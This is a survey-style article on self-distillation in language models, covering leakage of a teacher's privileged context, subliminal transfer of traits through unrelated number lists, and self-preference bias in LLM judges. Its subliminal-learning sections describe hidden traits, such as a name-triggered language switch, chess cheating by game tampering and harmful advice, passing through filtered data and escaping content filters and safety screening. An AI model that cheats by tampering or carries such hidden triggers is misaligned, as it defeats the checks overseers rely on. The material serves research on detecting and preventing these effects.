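Some of the words with high divergence refer to the teacher's prompt. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) found that the token "hint" consistently had very high divergence. A student that learns to write such words will mention text that isn't in its own prompt.

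### Why the student cannot match a better-informed teacher

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, give an example of this. A model trained with OPSD was working on a question about a sample mean when it wrote that "the reference solution says 'No'", noticed that this contradicted its own calculation, and started to re-examine its work. Its prompt contained no reference solution. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is training with an automatic check of the answer, as in GRPO.)

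They argue that OPSD sets the student an impossible task. In the smallest case, a problem has two equally likely reference solutions. With one of them in its prompt, the teacher writes the token A with certainty, and with the other it writes B. The student can't tell which solution the teacher has. If the student gives A a probability of *p*, its expected loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-\ln p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(-\ln(1-p)\big)$$

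The best choice is *p* = ½, which leaves a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. Giving A a probability of *p* = 0.9 would raise the expected loss to about 1.20. More training or capacity can't reduce the student's expected loss below ln 2 unless the student can infer which solution the teacher is using.

Yang and colleagues prove the general version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPSD}} = \mathcal{L}^{*} + I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t})$$

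The first term, $\mathcal{L}^*$, is the divergence between the student's prediction and the teacher's average prediction over all possible solutions. Training can reduce it to zero. The second term is the mutual information between the next token $Y_t$ and the solution *R*, given the problem *X* and the text so far. It measures how much the teacher's prediction depends on which solution it is given, and the student can't change it. In the example with A and B, it equals ln 2.

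A loss that can't reach zero isn't harmful in itself. Ordinary training on human text has one too, because most sentences can continue in several ways. The harm comes from individual updates. Even after the student gives A and B a probability of one half each, an example with A raises A's probability and lowers B's, and an example with B does the opposite. These updates cancel out if both solutions keep appearing for the same problem. But a training set usually has one solution per problem, so every pass moves the student in the same direction. The student can then lower its training loss by memorizing which solution belongs to which problem, which Yang and colleagues see as the origin of the leakage.

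However, memorization probably doesn't explain the phrase "the reference solution". Every teacher prompt in OPSD contains a solution, so the teacher may mention one whichever solution it has. If so, the phrase is part of the teacher's average prediction, and a student that matched this average perfectly would write it too. The student may therefore cite a missing solution more because it copied the teacher's wording than because of the mutual information term.

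### Early gain and later decline

Yang and colleagues tracked OPSD for 100 training steps. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell, while references to missing information kept rising. The divergence between teacher and student dropped briefly, then settled near its starting level. With a separate teacher that had the same prompt as the student, the divergence fell steadily.

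They explain the two phases by splitting each update into a useful part, which moves the student towards the teacher's average prediction, and a part specific to the solution in the prompt. At first the student is far from the average prediction, so the useful part is larger. As the student gets closer, the useful part shrinks but the solution-specific part doesn't, so the solution-specific part eventually becomes larger.

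The measurements are consistent with this account but don't prove it. In the main comparison, the learning rate for OPSD was ten times that for GRPO, and a high rate alone could cause an early peak. However, Kim and colleagues found that lowering the rate with SDPO only delayed the decline.

Simplifying the teacher's targets did not stop the leakage. One variant kept only the teacher's most likely token at each position and leaked the most. Another considered only the student's most likely token and leaked the least, but its leakage still grew during training.

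### Letting the reward set the direction

The proposed fix, called RLSD, limits what the teacher can decide. A check of the final answer determines whether training makes a rollout more or less likely, and the self-teacher only adjusts how much each token counts. The advantage of the token $y_t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = A \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\left(\frac{p_T(y_t)}{p_S(y_t)}\right)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)},\; 0.8,\; 1.2\right)$$

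where *A* is the rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage and "clip" keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3. In the successful rollout of the earlier group of four, the ratio of 2 becomes 1.2, and the token's advantage rises from +1.73 to +2.08. In a failed rollout, the ratio is inverted to 0.5 and becomes 0.8, so the advantage changes from −0.58 to −0.46. The teacher's support can increase a token's credit or soften its blame, but it can't turn one into the other.

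Yang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text. The table gives its average accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.49 |
| OPSD | 52.49 |
| SDPO | 52.74 |
| GRPO and OPSD losses added together | 52.91 |
| GRPO | 53.86 |
| RLSD | 56.18 |

RLSD also needed less information than OPSD. Its teacher saw only the final answer, while the OPSD teacher saw full reasoning from a much larger model. Adding an outside reward to OPSD did not achieve this result, since the combined loss did worse than GRPO alone.

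The gain is surprisingly large given how little the teacher contributed. At the start of training, the adjusted advantage and the plain GRPO advantage had equal weight, and the adjusted advantage's weight fell to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. The teacher could therefore change an advantage by at most 10%, and the last 150 steps were ordinary GRPO. The comparison gives one score per method, so only repeated runs would show how much of the 2.3-point lead over GRPO is chance.

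### Leakage in tool use

Penaloza and colleagues got better results from privileged context, and leakage into their student did not grow. They trained models on multi-step tasks, including customer service for an online shop and travel planning. The privileged context came from successful attempts by DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model. It was a list of the tools that model had used, the same list with the exact inputs, or a hint the trained model wrote after reading the attempt.

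In their main method, one set of weights serves as teacher and student at once. The teacher attempts the task with the extra information in its prompt and earns rewards. The same attempts train the student to act without that information. A penalty on the divergence between the two roles keeps them close together. The researchers also tested a version of on-policy self-distillation that combines an outside reward with a reverse KL term.

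| Training of Qwen3-8B | Shop tasks | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Self-distillation with reward | 27.3% | 37.5% |
| Main method, best variant | 31.1% | 44.1% |

To measure leakage, they searched the model's messages for words such as "hint", "secret" and "privileged information". When the model had the extra information in its prompt, as the teacher does, the share of attempts containing these words rose during training for all three kinds of context. The share was highest with the list of tools and lowest with the model's own hints. Penalizing these words reduced the share modestly and made no difference to performance. When they tested Qwen3-8B without the information, as the student, the share did not rise over 300 training steps.

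It did not spread to the student, although it did in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, possibly because of the outside reward. A model acting as a shop assistant will usually fail the task if it relies on an order number it hasn't looked up, and OPSD has no outside reward to catch this. The kind of context may matter too, because a list of actions gives the model less wording to copy than a worked solution does.

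A word search finds a student that mentions a hint, but it misses one that skips a necessary question because the teacher already had the answer. A better test would count actions that the student's own prompt and earlier steps can't justify.

### Giving the teacher less to pass on

The mutual information argument suggests giving the teacher a less specific context. The teacher's output can depend on its context only to the extent that the context can't be predicted from the problem. A student can often tell that a question belongs to number theory, so that label gives the teacher almost nothing the student lacks. The exact steps of a particular solution are much harder to guess, so they can give the teacher more information that the student lacks.

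In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of context in OPSD. Three were short hints that a large model wrote after reading each reference solution: the name of a strategy, a way of framing the problem that doesn't depend on any method, and a category such as the area of mathematics. The other two were the full solution and the final answer alone. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, using the best checkpoint for each exam.

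| Teacher's context | Average length in tokens | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Strategy | 39 | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Framing | 25 | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 18 | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer only | – | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The full solution worked best for the smallest model, which may need the worked steps. For the two larger models, all three short hints did slightly better. Tian and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds for the full solution, the framing and the category. Averaged over all checkpoints, the framing and category hints each beat the full solution by about 1.0 point on the 4B model and by 0.5 to 0.6 on the 8B model. These small gains were consistent across seeds. The comparison has no student whose teacher was given only the problem, so we can't tell whether a category label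 helps or just does less harm than a solution.

At every model size, the full solution also changed the untrained model's predictions the most. But even the category label changed them much more than the thinking template alone did. Since the student could often infer the category, some of that change may occur simply because having a hint in the prompt affects how the model writes.

Tian and colleagues measured leakage in the hints, which sometimes gave away the answer despite instructions not to. This happened in 1.42% of strategies, 0.33% of framings and 0.08% of categories. When Qwen3-8B wrote the hints instead, the rate for strategies rose to 4.17%. Developers need to check what hints reveal, because even one that looks abstract can contain specific information. The researchers did not count how often the trained students referred to missing information.

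Another option is to stop the teacher from depending on one version of a solution. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *One Teacher, Many Views*, kept the problem and the student's text fixed and replaced one correct solution with another. In one case, the teacher's five most likely next tokens before and after the change shared only one token. The student would have received quite different corrections for the same text, though both solutions were right.

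The example with A and B could be fixed by showing the teacher each solution separately and averaging its predictions. The target would then be one half for each token, which the student can match exactly. Saadi and Wang prove that such an average is the best target for the forward KL. Their method, however, uses four copies of one solution instead of different solutions. It hides a random 30% of the tokens in each copy for the Qwen3 models and averages the teacher's four predictions. If that solution leads to A, the average may still favour A. The method mainly reduces dependence on the solution's exact wording and individual steps.

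In a test on 500 problems, averaging made the teacher less sensitive to the choice of solution on 80.4% of them. The average uncertainty of its predictions hardly changed, so averaging did not work by making them vaguer. Across four models, students scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher on the three exams than with plain OPSD. For Qwen3-4B and 8B, the OPSD scores are the same as the best-checkpoint results published by Zhao and colleagues, so the uncertainty in those results also applies to these small differences. An experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B suggests that averaging matters more than hiding. Plain OPSD scored 40.1%, compared with 40.3% using one partial copy and 41.2% averaging four. Saadi and Wang did not measure references to missing solutions either, so they did not test whether averaging prevents them.

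### Can a student reveal its training records?

A student can reveal something about its teacher's information even if it never mentions that information. Suppose a hospital trains a model on case descriptions and puts confidential expert notes in the teacher's prompt. The student never receives the notes, but they influence every correction it learns from. Someone who already knows a case and its notes might be able to find out whether the hospital used them. This kind of attack, called membership inference, reveals that a record was part of the training data, but not necessarily what the record contains.

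In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could identify a student's training records, using fifteen models trained by on-policy distillation for mathematics, medicine and programming. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Their test averaged 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the strongest earlier method on each model. Many earlier methods examine how likely the model is to produce the reference answer, but on-policy distillation never trains the student to reproduce that answer, so the evidence appears mainly in the student's own writing. The test still worked without access to the model's token probabilities, though less accurately.

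These models learned from a separate teacher, but Lu and colleagues also trained one student on mathematics with a frozen copy of itself as the teacher. This student exposed less about its records than the student with an outside teacher at every checkpoint compared, but exposure grew with training for both. That fits the concern about repeatedly training on one fixed solution per problem.

On Qwen3-1.7B, limiting each record's influence on the weights and adding random noise brought the test close to guessing. This protection, which also involved training only a small set of added weights, reduced the gain from distillation from 5.0 points to 1.7 in mathematics and from 4.0 points to almost nothing in medicine.

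## Can the teacher pass on traits through data that never mention them?

A student can also pick up a preference or habit from its teacher by training on text about something else. Nobody reading that text can see the trait in it, so the student is doing more than copying the teacher's wording. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning.

### The owl experiment

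In the original design, a system prompt (instructions placed ahead of the conversation) tells the teacher model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The researchers give the teacher a few numbers, ask it to continue the list, and discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The student is a copy of the same starting model without the owl prompt. After fine-tuning on the number lists, the student names the owl as its favourite animal much more often. The researchers also train a control student the same way on numbers from the model without the owl prompt, to check whether training on numbers alone changes the preference.

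*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the design of the main experiments with open models because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service those experiments used. Each student was trained on 10,000 filtered number lists. The results on Qwen2.5-7B supported the original finding overall, although students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. In a test with politicians, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a teacher that favored Trump named him in about 78%. The effect was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B.

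The training method matters as much as the model. Most of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect exists only because of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that LoRA makes the effect much easier to produce but isn't necessary. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student that updated all its weights named cats 3% of the time, while a student with a rank-1 correction did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full training also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of lists many times did not have the same effect as adding new ones.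 Feng and colleagues suggest that a small correction or a large dataset pushes the student towards simple changes, such as a liking for cats, that fit all of the teacher's numbers at once.

### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start with the teacher's original weights. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step that gives it a trait. If the student then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's and, to first order, can't make the student worse at whatever the teacher's step improved.

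The argument is short. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, δ the teacher's small change to them, and *J* the matrix that describes how the outputs on some input *x* respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs are then approximately

$$f(x;\theta_0+\delta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + J\delta$$

A student that starts at θ₀ and reduces its squared error against these outputs changes its weights by

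$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J\,\delta$$

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

$$\delta^\top \Delta = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so whatever *x* is about, the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction. If the teacher took a step $\delta = -\alpha\nabla L$ to reduce a loss *L*, the student's step changes *L* by about $-(\eta/\alpha)\|J\delta\|^2$, which is zero or negative. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a closely related result for a network with separate outputs for the trait and for imitation.

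In a simple example, the teacher and student each have two weights, *a* and *b*, that start at 0. Training in the trait raises the teacher's *a* to 0.1. An unrelated output equals *a* + *b*, so it also rises to 0.1. The student trains only on that output. Gradient descent raises each of its weights to 0.05, which matches the output and gives the student half of the trait. In a student with different starting weights, the same output might depend only on *b*, and matching it would leave *a* unchanged.

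The theorem covers only one small step and doesn't give the size of the effect. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a full training run with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Their student trained only on images of random noise, learning to match three extra outputs that had played no part in the teacher's training. It still recognized 55.3% of digits on average, where guessing gives about 10%. The update for imitation and the update for digit recognition pointed slightly the same way on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075. Even an overlap this small can add up over many steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

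Changing the teacher more doesn't always increase transfer. In similar digit experiments, *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that the student improved as the teacher moved further from the starting point they shared, then got worse once the teacher had moved so far that the linear approximation no longer held.

### What follows for a model that teaches itself

A teacher with the same weights, context and settings as the student gives no training signal, so it can't pass on a trait. The risk in self-teaching should therefore come from the teacher's prompt, its effort setting, or the two sets of weights drifting apart over training rounds. This is an inference from the argument above, and researchers have tested only parts of it.

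The owl experiment tests the effect of the prompt, because its teacher and student start with identical weights. The theorem doesn't cover this case directly, since a prompt changes a model's predictions without changing its weights. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, point out that the experiment is a form of context distillation. They prove that, with unlimited unfiltered data, no other system prompt would predict the teacher's answers better than the one that produced them. So anything in a self-teacher's prompt that shifts its predictions, including instructions unrelated to the task, can in principle reach the student.

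The closest evidence on drift comes from teachers that researchers made harmful on purpose. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on bad advice or critiques in medicine or sport, then used them to teach fresh copies of the original model on harmless prompts. The original model gave harmful but coherent answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers 83.3%. Students trained on the teachers' filtered text reached 57.6%. Students trained by on-policy distillation reached 67.2%, although the teacher wrote none of their training text. With maths problems as the prompts, the figure was 24.5%, still well above the original model's.

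Drift toward the teacher can also help the student. Askin and colleagues made student models harmful, then had an unmodified model teach them, and the students returned to nearly normal behavior. A teacher that is a frozen copy of the initial weights, as in OPSD, may likewise correct bad habits the student acquires during training.

None of these experiments varies reasoning effort, so that part of the inference remains untested. Feng and colleagues also list on-policy self-distillation among the settings where nobody yet knows whether their findings hold.

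### Can a trait pass between different models?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, got the same result with a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained a Nemotron model on its answers to unrelated questions. The Nemotron student counted correctly 9.5% of the time, and its control 9.3%. Direct training raised the student's accuracy to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the skill.

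Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer can happen between different models. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small research models, and varied what the teacher and student had in common. For each kind of pair, they trained many students on number lists under different settings. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every control student, and the median gain among those students in percentage points. Fewer than 5% would usually beat every control by chance.

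| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer also occurred between OLMo models trained on different corpora, so the teacher and student don't need to share starting weights. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives conditions under which imitation moves the student toward the teacher but doesn't rule out others. Still, transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student share a model. The gains between different models would be even smaller if they included students that failed to beat the controls, and the largest gains in Pythia often came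 after long training that had also damaged the student's language ability.

In on-policy distillation, however, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and teachers from the student's own base model had no consistent advantage. These teachers supplied probabilities for the whole vocabulary, including animal names that never appeared in the text. Tang and colleagues also tested a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens. When they removed animal names from the loss in that version, transfer from a small Pythia to a larger one almost disappeared, while transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but not to zero. Much of the transfer between different models therefore came from the teacher's probabilities for the animal names, which any student with the same vocabulary can learn from.

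Faint clues in the text can explain how traits pass on in other cases. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of listing numbers, and its preferences can reach students from other model families. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found the filtered answers still contained subtle traces of the preference, which human readers and language models could often identify.

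### What carries the trait?

One explanation is that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed direction that shifts a model's behavior when added to its internal activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average change that a prompt such as "You love cats" makes to the teacher's activations. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Almost none of the preference reached the student when they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, and undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of its new preference. This could also explain why transfer between models is weak, since the same direction has different side effects on the numbers that different models write.

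A single direction doesn't explain all of the transfer. Dubiński and colleagues transferred the letter-counting skill between copies of one Qwen model, which raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best steering vector they trained directly on the task reached only 48.8%. For counts above ten, which the teacher had never practised, the student was right 11.1% of the time, compared with 0% for the steered model.

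Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that liking cats affects a model's numbers mostly through accidental interference inside the network, not through a meaningful association such as cats having nine lives. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if it relied on meaningful associations. This is compatible with a steering vector, because a direction that means "cats" can still affect numbers in ways unrelated to that meaning.

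However, the two accounts conflict on students of prompted teachers. Hadley and Gultepe found no resemblance between these students' activations and the cat vector. They built that vector by asking the model about cats, whereas Blank and colleagues used the effect of the teacher's actual prompt. The two groups may therefore have been looking for different directions.

Accidental links can't fully explain the transfer either, because related traits transfer together. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher a favourite from 30 colours, cities and animals, then measured how training changed the student's probability for all 30. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 of those a trait from the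 same group did. Prompts for similar traits also changed the teacher's probabilities for numbers in similar ways, which wouldn't happen if the link were completely random.

Researchers have also altered the data to find what carries the trait. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's answers, which changed their order but not their frequencies. Transfer in GPT-4.1 nano dropped sharply, which suggests that the trait depends on the order. Tang and colleagues removed even more information by replacing every number with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher used each number at the start of its lists. The Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect, and the OLMo students 5% to 36%. So in some models, number frequencies alone carry much of the trait.

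Paraphrasing also gives mixed results. Hadley and Gultepe cite work in which it destroyed the signal, while Askin and colleagues cite studies in which traits still passed through paraphrased text. The result probably depends on which model does the paraphrasing, since a model with the trait can introduce its own signal into the new wording.

### What a content filter misses

Content filters look for text that expresses the trait, but the data may contain none. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiment, a simple classifier trained to distinguish the numbers of a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones scored 0.53, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Askin and colleagues filtered during on-policy distillation, using another model to remove harmful student answers before each update. This discarded 15% to 20% of the rollouts, but the students became as harmful as they did without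 the filter. They picked up the harmful behavior from the teacher's scores on the harmless answers that remained.

The traits that pass a filter can be more serious than a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its predictions for number lists then answered 23.5% of such prompts in French, and none of the prompts with a man's name or no name. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its students, also trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Most of these students learned from the teacher's probabilities, as in token-level self-distillation. The French habit also passed through the written numbers alone, but only with 50 times as much data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*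 (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues found more generally that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Examining the data with the model itself can work better than reading the data. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that would make a dataset of numbers most probable. In 18 of 20 attempts, the resulting prompt named the teacher's favourite animal. The method sometimes worked even on datasets that had not changed the student, so it could serve as a warning before training.

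Tests run after training can miss changes in the student. Nief and colleagues found that the preference often weakened or vanished when the student's system prompt differed from the one used in training. Feng and colleagues found students that gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal when asked directly but kept mentioning the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. Zhao and Zhong's results show that a test for the teacher's exact trait can also miss a larger change in a related one.

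## Does a model favour its own answers when it grades them?

When the teacher grades the student's answers, its preferences reach the student through the rewards. Models often favour their own answers, though less than early studies suggested. A strong model should win many comparisons because its answers are better, so self-preference refers only to the extra credit a model gives its own answer over an equally good one. To measure it, researchers have to establish that the two answers are equally good.

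### Separating bias from deserved marks

Tasks with checkable answers can help show whether a model favours its own answers because they are correct. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, general knowledge and programming. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, because judges often favour an answer for its position. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was correct, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

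Open-ended questions have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the combined verdict of three outside models instead. They measured bias as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the outside models give those answers. In comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B's answers, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a bias of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1.

Neither method shows that the judge favours an answer because it wrote it. A model that gets a problem wrong may find the same mistake convincing in anyone's answer. A model too weak to judge may just guess, which gives its own answers a win rate of about 50% even if they deserve 10%. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was inferior and replaced it with another model's inferior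 answer. Self-preference is then the difference

$$\Delta = P(\text{judge picks its own inferior answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's inferior answer})$$

where both answers compete against the same better one. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval questions, using the answers and outside verdicts that Chen, Wang and colleagues had published.

| Size of judge | Picks its own inferior answer | Difference from another model's inferior answer, in points |
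|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The control reverses the trend with judge size. The smallest judges picked inferior answers about half the time, as guessing would predict, whether the answers were their own or another model's. The larger judges made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them came from favouring their own text. Across all the experiments Roytburg and colleagues reran, about half of the earlier findings of self-preference lost statistical significance. Their headline figure of 89.6% is harder to use because the abstract and introduction describe it in conflicting ways.

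### How large is the bias?

With human ratings, researchers can estimate the bias statistically. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), nine models answered 596 prompts and graded all the answers, which people also rated. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

$$\text{score} = a_j + b_j \cdot \text{human rating} + g_j \cdot [\text{own answer}] + h_j \cdot [\text{same family}]$$

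Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. For judge *j*, $a_j$ accounts for its general strictness or leniency, $b_j$ measures how closely its scores follow the human ratings, $g_j$ is its self-preference, and $h_j$ is its bias towards other models of the same family.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mostly for being unfaithful to the source text. The biases were around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so even this small bias could change which of them ranks higher.

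Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found much larger effects when they compared only answers of nearly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two outside models scored the answers out of 10. The researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. They counted how often each judge picked its own answer whichever answer came first, then subtracted how often it picked a given answer when both came from other models.

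LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of such pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias in the other direction, at −22.9 points. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no clear bias. But a bias near zero doesn't prove that a judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B had no measurable bias, but it identified a clearly better answer only 51% of the time. There is stronger evidence that DeepSeek-V3-0324 is fair, as it had a bias of +2.4 points and 82% accuracy on clear cases.

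The subtraction removes a judge's general scoring habits, but not the general appeal of one model's answers. If every judge scored LongCat's answers higher because of their formatting, LongCat would appear to favour its own answers even though the other judges shared its preference. The outside scores reduce this problem only to the extent that they reflect the same preference.

### Bias towards the same family

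*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated family bias from self-preference by having no judge grade its own answers. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers from all four families. Each time, the judge divided one point between two answers, so the average score was 0.5.

Judges from all four model families scored their own family's answers higher than judges from other families scored the same answers. Qwen answers averaged 0.620 from Qwen judges and 0.544 from the others, while Yi answers averaged 0.497 from Yi judges and 0.421 from the others, a difference of 7.6 points in each case. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing the scores a judge gives its own family with those it gives other families is less fair, because the answers differ in quality. Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families and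 Yi's the weakest, so this comparison makes Qwen judges look strongly biased (0.620 for their own family and 0.460 for the others) and Yi judges look unbiased (0.497 and 0.501).

The increase persisted when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human judgements of quality. When a panel included one judge from the same model family as one of the two candidates, the panel's verdict differed from a balanced panel's in 18.5% of comparisons. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found family bias in the commercial GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral.

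### Why would a model prefer its own text?

A judge may favour its own answers because it recognizes its own writing. Chen, Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that were better at recognizing their own text also favoured it more. Training a model to recognize its own text also increases its self-preference, which is stronger evidence of a causal link than the correlation alone. Recognition explains family bias less easily, because those judges were reading text they hadn't written.

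Familiarity could explain both. A model assigns high probabilities to text that resembles what it would write, and it may grade text higher simply because it is easy to predict. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave the average token about twice the probability in same-family answers as in other answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%. The result doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, because good answers may also be easier to predict, in which case the judge would be right to prefer them.

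Text is familiar to a model partly because it shares the model's style. Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, which lowered the bias of the untuned Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The remaining bias may come from the content of the answers.

A judge can also favour a wrong answer because it would make the same mistake itself. In one reading-comprehension experiment, judges paraphrased their competitors' answers so that both answers sounded like their own. This made them more likely to pick their own wrong answers, perhaps because the answers no longer differed in style and the judges chose the one they agreed with. A judge that would accept the same mistake from any model does not strictly have a self-preference, but its verdict is still wrong.

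### Are reasoning models fairer judges?

Reasoning before the verdict seems to reduce this bias most when the answers can be checked. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step, and least often when they were models trained to reason at length. The improvement was greater in maths and programming than in general knowledge.

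The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces self-preference on open-ended questions. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three models built on Qwen2.5-32B. The ordinary instruct model had a bias of 2.6 points, while the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, had biases of 4.8 and 0.6. Yang and colleagues found that asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes increased the bias slightly. Roytburg and colleagues, using their control, found only limited evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference. Reasoning may therefore help a judge find errors without changing which of two sound answers it picks.

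Some figures for individual reasoning models are unreliable. Yang and colleagues report an overall bias of +12.4 points for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, but between +33.6 and +54.0 on the three task types that make up 86% of the questions, and these figures can't all be right. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking identified clearly better answers only 55% and 51% of the time, so their bias scores mean little.

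### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that has learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge these students against each other.

The leakage score for two judges measures how far each student's win rate from the judge it learned from exceeds the average of its win rates from both judges. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is then 20% above the average of 50%. If Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above that student's average, the leakage score is 20%.

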